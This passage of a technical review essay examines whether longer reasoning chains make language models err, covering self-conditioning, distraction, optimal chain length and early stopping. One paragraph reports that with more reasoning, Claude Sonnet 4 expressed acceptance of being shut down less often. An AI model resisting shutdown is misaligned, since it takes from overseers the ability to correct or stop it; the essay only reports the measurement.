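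Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the longer input or the model's own mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, so length did some harm. With the number of turns fixed, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

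Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong totals in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake, and that larger models are better at predicting the most likely continuation.

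*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how earlier errors make later ones more likely. The chance of an error at step $t$ is $q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $q$ is the initial error rate and $c$ is how strongly earlier errors influence later steps. With $q$ at 1 per cent and $c$ at 0.03, the error rate would pass 4 per cent by step 50. The paper presents the formula only as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

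Earlier mistakes no longer lowered accuracy when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models write a reasoning chain in each turn. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier total in the history was wrong. The researchers give two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for success rather than for continuing its input in the most likely way. The other is that the program deleted each chain before the next turn, and the new chains did not refer back to earlier answers.

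Prompting Gemma3 models to reason did not stop them from self-conditioning when Sinha and colleagues filled the history with chains that contained errors. Telling models to recheck their last total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text made it reach its input limit sooner. Rechecking barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a proof or a long calculation may depend on a line from much earlier. Hiding turns also removes text the model has already written, which a decoding constraint cannot do.

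Reasoning greatly increased the length of task that models could complete. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 failed to add more than six words in a single turn. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 words and still be right at least 80 per cent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models of 2025. If GPT-5 had corrected none of its mistakes, the compounding formula would put its accuracy per word at about 99.99 per cent. Long chains can evidently be very reliable when each step is easy.

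The frequency of self-conditioning in practice is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, but they admit that deciding which steps were wrong on such tasks is subjective.

### Wrong reasoning on the same problem

The histories that did not disturb the Qwen3 reasoning models contained only wrong totals. Within a single chain, the wrong reasoning also stays in the input. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Contextual Drag*. They gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. They used problems that good open models solved only some of the time.

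Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. After seeing one wrong solution, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9 to 17.5 per cent on problems from the 2024 AIME, whereas Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8 per cent. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which four numbers must combine to make 24, new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts made without seeing it. A model may therefore reject an approach and still produce a similar one.

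The harm also grows with repetition. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation as though the model had given them in earlier turns. Performance dropped by a further 14 per cent or more when the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. This is some evidence that redundant text is harmful when it repeats a mistake.

Training may reduce these effects, but results differ by method. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate chains in which a correction followed an inserted error. The models improved little, apparently in part because their own mistakes differed from the inserted ones, and they often repeated a mistake just after flagging it. Nam and colleagues had more success when they put wrong answers in the input during reinforcement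 learning, which fits the suggestion that reinforcement learning made the Qwen3 reasoning models robust. Imitation can also work. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of starting afresh after rejecting a solution, and its score on the AIME problems rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, still below the 51.9 per cent it reached when shown no wrong solution.

### Errors of different kinds

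Keeping a running total takes several abilities, so an error in the total doesn't show which one failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measures three abilities separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record it had to write a counter that rises by one, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its earlier answers stayed in the input.

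Over 20 runs, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed roughly level. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 per cent of steps in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second, mainly because the model failed to recognise codes from much earlier and reported new codes as old. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps before the first error, so self-conditioning can't be the whole cause, though that comparison included only a handful of errors.

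Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding hardly changed. The interruption may matter more than its content, because the counter also failed in every run when the text was a list of the codes already seen, which was useful for spotting duplicates. It failed about as often with a list of unrelated codes in the same format.

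Serval added 10 to one of the model's own counter values, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the false number. This harm differs from self-conditioning because every later step was correct apart from the value it started with. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

Serval also tested whether such a reminder could protect the counter from the irrelevant text, in runs of 200 records:

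| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Irrelevant block | 15 |
| Irrelevant block and the exact count | 0 |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 |

A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. In eight of the 15 runs that needed one, the counter recovered for at least five steps, but it later failed again in four of those eight.

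The results complicate the case against redundancy, although they come from one small model family on an artificial task, and a reasoning model might not need the reminder. The reminder contained only information that the model could have worked out from the input, and a reader of the finished record might have labelled it repetitive, yet with it the model made no counter errors. However, the reminder was always correct because Serval's program supplied it, whereas a model that restates its own results would also repeat the wrong ones.

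## Whether longer chains cause errors or only accompany hard questions

Hard questions tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers, and these invented figures show how misleading that can be:

| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 51 of 100 right (51%) |

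Long chains are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but much less accurate overall because most of them come from hard questions. Shortening chains because of the overall accuracy in the bottom row could therefore lower accuracy on both kinds of question.

Much of the evidence against long chains resembles the bottom row. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that incorrect responses were significantly longer than correct ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions by the average length of models' reasoning and found that accuracy fell as length rose. They took this as a sign that the questions with long chains were harder.

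Chain length is also too poor a measure of difficulty to be used to control for it. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which chain length often reflected how close a problem was to the training data. In another study they cite, models wrote more as problems became more complex but less on the most complex ones, even though they had not reached their token limit.

Differences in ability complicate comparisons between models. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher. But GPT-6 Astra is newer and was trained differently, so its shorter output may not be why it scored higher.

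### Several answers to the same question

Because sampling is random, a model that answers the same question many times writes chains of different lengths, and comparing them holds the question's difficulty constant. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) compared the shortest and longest chains for each question with a randomly chosen one. Taking the shortest raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model, while taking the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The researchers excluded chains that reached the length limit before finishing, so endless loops can't explain the difference.

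The effect of chain length seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that length made little difference on easy questions, and that accuracy on the hardest ones was low at every length. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when a chain was about as long as the average correct chain or slightly shorter, and lower when it was much shorter or much longer. The method may exaggerate this peak, because it measures every chain against the average and spread of the correct ones alone. When a question has only a few correct chains, the wrong ones are likely to fall far from that average.

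Even with the question held fixed, a failed first idea can lead to both a long chain and a wrong answer. Suppose a model attempts the same question 100 times. In 60 attempts, its first idea works. These chains run to 2,000 tokens, and 90 per cent of them end in the right answer. In the other 40, the first idea fails and the model tries another. These chains run to 6,000 tokens, and half of them end in the right answer. The short chains are far more accurate, but stopping the long ones at 2,000 tokens would force the model to answer from an idea that had just failed and lose most of the 20 right answers that the second idea produced.

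When von Recum and colleagues inserted a Wikipedia paragraph into models' reasoning chains, most of the models wrote far more and still reached the right answer. Picking the shortest of several finished chains may be a good way to choose an answer, but its success doesn't show that cutting the longer chains short would have improved their answers.

### The inverted U

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More is Less* that accuracy first rises and then falls as the number of steps grows. They asked Qwen2.5 models, which can reason step by step but are not reasoning models in the sense used here, for 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion weights and at 4 for the one with 72 billion. In a separate test on 100 questions, the smallest model's best length rose with difficulty (correlation 0.57).

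For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. Part of that gap is probably luck, because Wu and colleagues chose the best length using the same scored answers they used to measure the gap.

Other studies find the same general pattern. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds a different best length for each combination of model and task. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) finds that, in three model families, the best length rises from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and falls as models become more capable.

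Wu and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they could set the length themselves. They trained small models to add lists of numbers in steps of different sizes. A chain for 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 can do one addition at a time, which takes six steps, or three at a time, which takes two. For sums with 24 additions, one model scored as follows:

| Steps in the chain | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
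|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

The sums are equally hard in every column, so difficulty can't explain the decline. When Wu and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, its outputs shifted towards chains of five steps.

They explain the curve with a formula. At each step, the model has to pose the right sub-question and then answer it correctly. Let $T$ be the number of additions in the task, $N$ the number of steps, $M$ the largest number of additions the model can do in one step, and $C$ the size of the hardest task its training covers. In the simplest version, accuracy is

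$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

Here $T/C$ is the chance of posing the wrong sub-question, $T/(NM)$ is the chance of answering a sub-question wrongly, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Adding steps makes each sub-question easier but gives the model more chances to go wrong. Accuracy is highest at

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right)$$

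where $W_{-1}$ is a branch of the Lambert W function, which solves equations of the form $we^w = x$. The best length is inversely proportional to the model's ability $M$ and rises with the difficulty $T$. The best amount of work per step also rises with difficulty, so a harder task calls for bigger steps as well as more of them.

A simplified example shows the two effects working against each other. Set $\alpha$ and $T/M$ to 1 and fix the chance of a wrong sub-question at 2 per cent. Accuracy after $N$ steps is then $((1-1/N)(0.98))^N$:

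| Steps | All sub-answers right | All sub-questions right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 96% | 24% |
| 6 | 33% | 89% | 30% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 24% |
| 50 | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The best length is six steps. For a model twice as able, with $1/N$ replaced by $0.5/N$, it is three steps, with an accuracy of 54 per cent. The example is simplified. Its numbers do not come from a real model, and in the full formula a harder task would also raise the 2 per cent.

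Like the compounding formula, this one leaves out the correction of earlier mistakes, which could make accuracy level off instead of falling towards zero. Wu and colleagues treat rechecking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a task and do not model them separately.

The longest chains in the addition task also contain no noise. They are long because they split the work into small steps, each of which is needed for the answer. The experiment therefore shows that too many steps can lower accuracy, but not that longer chains contain more useless text or that such text causes errors. A decoding rule that cut off a 24-step chain halfway would leave half the numbers unadded. To benefit from a shorter chain, the model would have to take larger steps from the start.

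### Telling a model to reason for longer

Researchers can also control how much a model reasons. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one set-up, they imposed a reasoning budget, using either prompts such as "think harder" with a token limit or OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. In the other, they let the model determine the length, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

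They designed or chose their main tasks to expose failures. In the simplest, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then up to five irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of Python code, and then has to say how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with mathematical distractions, and to about 80 per cent with code when a larger reasoning budget was imposed. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with mathematical distractions, and improved with a larger budget when the distractions were code.

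In the chains Gema and colleagues read, the reasoning first followed the distractions, then turned to the simple answer, then returned to the distractions. The noise here came from the question, and longer reasoning gave it more chances to enter the chain.

Familiar wording caused a related failure. One question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, but the task is only to count the rooms. Models matched this to the birthday paradox and attempted a complicated solution. With an imposed reasoning budget, adding distractions tended to raise accuracy, apparently because they disguised the paradox.

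Two other tasks gave mixed results:

- **Predicting students' grades from their habits.** As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Its predictions became worse. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their grades largely corrected this.
- **Logic puzzles with many clues.** When models chose their own length, their longer chains did worse. With imposed budgets, Claude Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered, while most changes for o3 were within the margin of error. On the largest puzzles, which contained no distracting clues, o3 did better with more reasoning.

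Gema and colleagues also asked models about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressing acceptance fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 per cent. This change in what the models express is not direct evidence about reasoning errors.

The results with imposed budgets are the best evidence here that extra reasoning can cause errors, because the researchers set its length. But the effect is far from general. Accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, even on GSM-IC, whose questions contain irrelevant sentences. Asking a model to think harder also changes more than the length of its reasoning. If the question is about two pieces of fruit, for example, the request may lead the model to treat it as a trick question.

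In the logic puzzles, and for DeepSeek-R1 in the counting task, accuracy fell more clearly with length when models chose the length themselves than when they were given a budget. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest responses to 30 per cent in its longest, but showed no such fall with imposed budgets. This would be expected if a long chain is partly a symptom of difficulty. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that an explicit budget discourages aimless exploration. The difference may also arise partly because asking for more reasoning increased the actual length only modestly.

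### Less consistent answers

Long reasoning might also change which errors a model makes without changing how many. To study this, Hägele and colleagues divide error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it answers a question repeatedly, such as always choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the part that comes from answers differing between attempts. Two models might each answer ten two-option questions many times and both be right 50 per cent of the time. If the first always gets the same five right and the other five wrong, its incoherence is 0. If the second gets each question right half the time, its incoherence, measured with squared error, is 0.5. A third model that gets every question right 90 per cent of the time would have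 an incoherence of 0.9, so a more accurate model can be more incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. Incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder. To control for difficulty, they split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length for that question. Incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, but accuracy was about the same in both halves.

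The similar accuracy counts against the claim that longer chains err more. It may not contradict Hassid and colleagues, who compared the shortest and longest chains on different benchmarks. Splitting at the median groups chains just above the median with extremely long ones, so it could miss harm that occurs only in the longest few.

The rise in incoherence is also hard to interpret. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that short arguments may support fewer of the possible answers than long ones. If so, long chains would lead to more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of which model wrote them. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that "incoherence" in this technical sense differs from its everyday meaning.

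Imposed budgets again gave a different result from natural variation in chain length. Larger budgets raised accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably improve backtracking and error correction. Long chains can therefore accompany less consistent answers even though giving the same models a larger reasoning budget improves their answers.

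### Two explanations for the downturn

In Wu and colleagues' simplest formula, a step is equally likely to go wrong wherever it comes in the chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that later steps are less reliable in tasks where a model has to track an exact state, such as the order of 16 items after a series of swaps. A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. As the chain grows, attention spreads over more text, and the model gets worse at picking out the current state. The paper estimates that attention's total capacity is far more than these tasks require, so it proposes that the limit is how well each step can retrieve the state.

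For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the paper sets the error rate at step $d$ at about $0.02 + 0.001d$. The chance of completing $d$ steps without an error is then at most about

$$\exp(-0.02d - 0.0005d^2)$$

Predicted accuracy falls to one half at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 if the error rate stayed at 2 per cent. On the swapping puzzles, GPT-4o's measured accuracy fell from 78 per cent at 10 moves to 34 per cent at 30. Across the twelve models tested, accuracy fell to one half at between 19 and 31 moves.

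Training on chains of the best length should help a great deal if the only problem is that models choose steps of the wrong size, but it should help little if later steps are unreliable because of how attention works. The paper counts a gain of at least 5 points as support for the first explanation and a gain of less than 3 as support for the second, which is its own. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions that used the fewest possible moves raised accuracy on the deeper puzzles by only 0.9 points. In Wu and colleagues' addition task, by contrast, a six-layer model trained on chains of the best length outperformed a nine-layer model trained on mixed lengths.

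This is weak evidence against Wu and colleagues' account, because they never predicted a gain of 5 points and the test used only one small model. More importantly, the best chain length in their sense depends on how much the model can do in one step, so it may differ from the fewest moves that solve a puzzle.

A better argument for the attention account is that GPT-4o's accuracy fell faster with depth than a constant error rate would produce. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that length alone does harm, though the largest models in their experiment were not affected. But the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11 per cent of the growth in error that *The Deterministic Horizon* needs to explain. The paper attributes the rest to weaker attention to the relevant tokens, which it did not measure separately.

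The explanations lead to different remedies. Wu and colleagues would have a model take fewer, larger steps, while *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends handing the tracking to a program. The twelve models scored 76 to 94 per cent with access to an exact puzzle solver and 17 to 42 per cent without it.

Neither explanation depends on noise. A puzzle that needs 30 moves still needs 30 moves after a decoding rule removes every repetition. Useless text might do harm by spreading attention further, but these experiments did not vary the amount of useless text while keeping the moves fixed. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only about 1 point.

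### Where more reasoning helps

The strongest objection to short chains is that many questions need a minimum amount of reasoning. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested many prompts asking for different kinds of brevity. Whether a model solved a question depended mainly on whether its chain exceeded a length threshold specific to that question, and much less on the style of abbreviation. If this is right, shortening a chain does no harm until it falls below the threshold, at which point the model no longer solves the question.

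Experiments with larger budgets support the objection. In *s1* (2025), a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rises with the length of its reasoning, reaching 57 per cent at 7,320 tokens, the longest setting plotted. The gains eventually flatten out or meet the limit on input length, but flattening shows only that extra reasoning has stopped helping, not that it does harm. In a more extreme case, Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models could keep going for far longer when they wrote out their reasoning.

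The most capable models of late 2026 are reasoning models, and they solve problems far harder than those in most of these experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a combined index of many benchmarks, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59 points), both at their highest effort settings. Extensive reasoning is therefore compatible with very high accuracy, but scores at the highest setting do not show how much of that accuracy comes from the extra reasoning, which would require scores for the same model at several settings.

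These models are not unusually wordy, either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that the model scored 61 points on an earlier version of the index and used 42 million output tokens, compared with medians of 36 points and 62 million tokens among comparable models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that more capable models need fewer steps, but it doesn't mean that an older model would improve if a rule forced it to write as little.

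The claim that longer chains are wrong more often is therefore too general. Extra reasoning lowered accuracy for some models on some tasks, mostly tasks designed to include distractions, and raised it on others. Because the best length varies with both the question and the model, a single limit on length is a poor remedy. A limit tight enough to shorten the reasoning on an easy question could stop the model before it finishes the reasoning a hard question needs.

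## When a model reaches the right answer and reasons past it

A length limit would do less damage if it could end each chain as soon as the model had the right answer. Whether this would raise accuracy depends on how often the model goes on to abandon that answer. Cutting one chain at many points can help measure this, because the question and the text before each cut stay the same. Comparing long chains with short ones can't settle it.

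### Cutting a chain and forcing an answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, trace the method to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its whole chain and its final answer.
2. The researchers keep only the first $k$ steps, beginning with $k = 0$, which means no reasoning at all.
3. They add the marker that closes the reasoning phase and the opening words of an answer, so that the model has to answer at once. The result is a trial answer.
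4. They check the trial answer and repeat the procedure with a larger $k$.

Averaging over many questions gives a curve of accuracy along the chain. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* plots a coarse curve for questions that the models had answered correctly. Given only the first quarter of the chain, the models still solved nearly half of these questions. They solved about three quarters of them with half the chain, and more than 90 per cent with three quarters of the chain. Cutting chains short also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

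The answer a model gives when interrupted, called a trial answer, may not appear anywhere in its chain. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, distinguishes trial answers from answers already stated in the text. Which kind a study counts may greatly affect how much of a chain looks redundant. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that 41 to 52 per cent of tokens come after the first trial answer that matches the model's final answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) appears to look only for answers stated in the text. It reports that the median share of text after the first right answer was 92 per cent on one benchmark, CogniLoad, and zero on three others, including the school arithmetic set GSM8K.

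Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* that interrupted models sometimes continue reasoning in the space meant for the answer. A trial answer may then depend on reasoning that isn't in the kept part of the chain.

### Verbose and harmful overthinking

Suppose a chain has $N$ steps, and let $z_k$ be 1 if the trial answer after $k$ steps is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first right answer comes after

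$$\tau = \min\{k : z_k = 1\}$$

steps, if there is one. Overthinking is any reasoning after step $\tau$. It is verbose if the final answer is still right ($z_N = 1$) and harmful if the final answer is wrong ($z_N = 0$).

In this invented example, four chains answer questions to which the right answer is 12:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (all) | Overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
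| Chain A | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | verbose |
| Chain B | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | harmful |
| Chain C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 | verbose |
| Chain D | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 15 | harmful |

Accuracy is 50 per cent at every cut from one step onwards, so no single stopping point does better than the full chains. But a rule that stopped each chain at its first right answer would score 100 per cent. Such a rule is called an oracle because applying it requires knowing the right answer in advance, so nobody can use it in practice.

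Every chain that ends right has at least one right trial answer, so an oracle can never score lower than the full chains. Its accuracy equals theirs plus the rate of harmful overthinking. The definition also counts chains B and D the same, although the trial answer stayed right for two steps in chain B and may have been only a lucky guess in chain D.

### How much accuracy the oracle gains

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) introduced these definitions and tested them mainly on five models that take images as well as text. Across six benchmarks, an average of 66.5 per cent of the full chains ended on the right answer, and another 10.1 per cent reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one. Many of the questions that the models could solve needed no chain.

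They also tested two models on text alone, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME questions, which have whole-number answers.

| | Qwen3, GPQA | InternS1, GPQA | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | InternS1, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no chain | 37.0% | 37.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with the full chain | 55.8% | 64.4% | 58.3% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy at the first right answer | 77.9% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 72.2% |
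| Average steps, full chain | 125.5 | 177.1 | 372.5 | 514.2 |
| Average steps, oracle | 28.9 | 30.9 | 29.9 | 144.9 |

For Qwen3, stopping at the right moment would help about as much as reasoning itself does. However, the AIME figures need caution because they may come from as few as 12 questions for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1. The figures are multiples of 1/12 and 1/18 respectively, which one chain for each of the 30 questions could not produce.

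Caldarella and colleagues examined what went wrong after the right answer in 4,842 harmful cases from the image tests. They had another model compare the last correct point in each chain with its end and classify the error as visual, calculation or logical. Calculation was not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. On MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, logical errors made up more than half of the cases for four of the five models. In one visual error, a model correctly counted six bricks, then stated that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. The invented missing bricks are a hallucination in the sense used here, so these cases link extra reasoning to hallucinations as well as reasoning errors.

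These labels can't rule out that the model's correct answer was a lucky guess. The judging model had to choose one of the three causes even when the case was ambiguous, and "logical" included any change of answer that new evidence didn't justify, such as abandoning a lucky guess.

### Stopping without the right answer

Caldarella and colleagues also tried a rule that anyone could use, which stops the chain once the trial answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

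| Stop after | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (full chain) | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| 5 unchanged answers | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| 2 unchanged answers | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

The strictest version removed 70 per cent of the steps and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that shortening chains reduces verbose overthinking but not harmful overthinking.

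But the rise in harmful overthinking is hard to reconcile with its definition. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking equals the share of chains with at least one right trial answer, and cutting a chain short cannot raise that share. Yet the sum is 76.6 per cent for the full chains and 82.7 per cent for the five-answer rule, so the rates probably come from different chains or different calculations. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on how harmful overthinking was calculated, and *CALM* (2026) reports a larger fall. A model with 7 billion weights scored 56.4 per cent on olympiad problems when it finished its chains, but 46.0 per cent when it stopped as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed.

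### Repeating each trial answer

A single trial answer depends partly on chance, so Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, asked for 16 trial answers at every cut, with cuts about 256 tokens apart. They used six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and each model wrote 16 chains for each of 963 questions from AIME, MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

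Let $P(k)$ be the share of right answers among the 16 after step $k$, $L(k)$ the number of tokens up to that point, $n$ the last step and $k^*$ the earliest step at which $P$ is highest. Guan and colleagues then measure redundancy and harm separately:

$$\text{Overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{Accuracy degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

If a chain of 8,000 tokens peaks at 14 right answers out of 16 after 2,000 tokens and ends with 12 out of 16, its overthinking ratio is 75 per cent and its accuracy degradation is 12.5 points. The averages over the six models were:

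| | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original answers | 67.2% | 94.6% | 63.2% | 62.1% | 71.8% |
| Tokens after the peak | 57.2% | 78.8% | 61.4% | 59.9% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy lost after the peak, in points | 4.88 | 1.83 | 16.98 | 12.42 | 9.03 |

Almost two thirds of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, and by the end of the chains accuracy had fallen 9.03 points. But it fell least on the benchmark with the most redundancy. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, redundancy and accuracy loss had a weak negative correlation (−0.33). This is evidence against the idea that redundant text itself makes answers worse, at least when the model already has the answer to an easy question.

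The token figure may be somewhat too high. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each trial answer, so a model could keep reasoning after the cut, and they did not count those tokens as part of the chain.

They also calculated the highest accuracy that three kinds of stopping rule could reach if each rule made every choice using the measured results. Full chains scored 72.3 per cent in the same test.

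| Kind of rule | What it chooses | Highest accuracy | Token budget needed to match full chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | For each question, the full chain or none | about 73% | 71.4% |
| Fixed budget | A token limit for each question | about 76% | 35.0% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each chain | about 81% | 14.2% |

The ceiling for early exit is the accuracy of the full chains plus the 9.03 points, so it is not separate evidence of harm. Routing gains less than one point even with perfect choices, so the model does better without reasoning on very few questions. The savings are larger and more certain than the gains in accuracy. Guan and colleagues adapted one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of their ceilings.

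### Lucky guesses

Both studies use the right answer to choose the best point in each chain, so a lucky guess looks like a point where the model had solved the problem. On questions with four options, an oracle choosing the best of ten independent random guesses would score $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 per cent.

Neighbouring cuts share most of their text, so ten cuts amount to fewer than ten independent guesses, but far fewer could produce the GPQA result. Qwen3's full chains were wrong on 44.2 per cent of the questions, and half of those chains had given the right answer at some earlier cut. When a chain ends on a wrong option, one of the other three is right. If its earlier answers included one of those three at random, it would be the right one a third of the time. If they included two, the right one would be among them two thirds of the time. The observed half lies between these, so random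 guessing could explain the whole effect if the chains gave one or two other options on average.

Trial answers seem to change often. In Datta and colleagues' tests with four-option questions, Qwen3-4B kept the same trial answer throughout 58.6 per cent of its chains and changed it about nine times per chain in the rest. The model quickly reversed most of these changes. Counting only answers that lasted several sentences cut the average across all chains from 3.59 changes to 0.61 on these questions, and from 7.15 to 1.64 on questions with numerical answers. A "first right answer" may therefore last only a sentence or two.

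Guessing matters most at the start of a chain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a simple model in which a system either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses right with probability $c$, its accuracy is

$$a = K + (1-K)c$$

Qwen3 scored 37.0 per cent on GPQA with no chain. With $c = 0.25$, this implies that it could answer 16 per cent of the questions without guessing and guessed another 21 per cent correctly. More than half of its right answers at the first cut would then be lucky guesses. If further reasoning changed one of these guesses to a wrong answer, the measure would count the change as harm done by reasoning.

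### The replies

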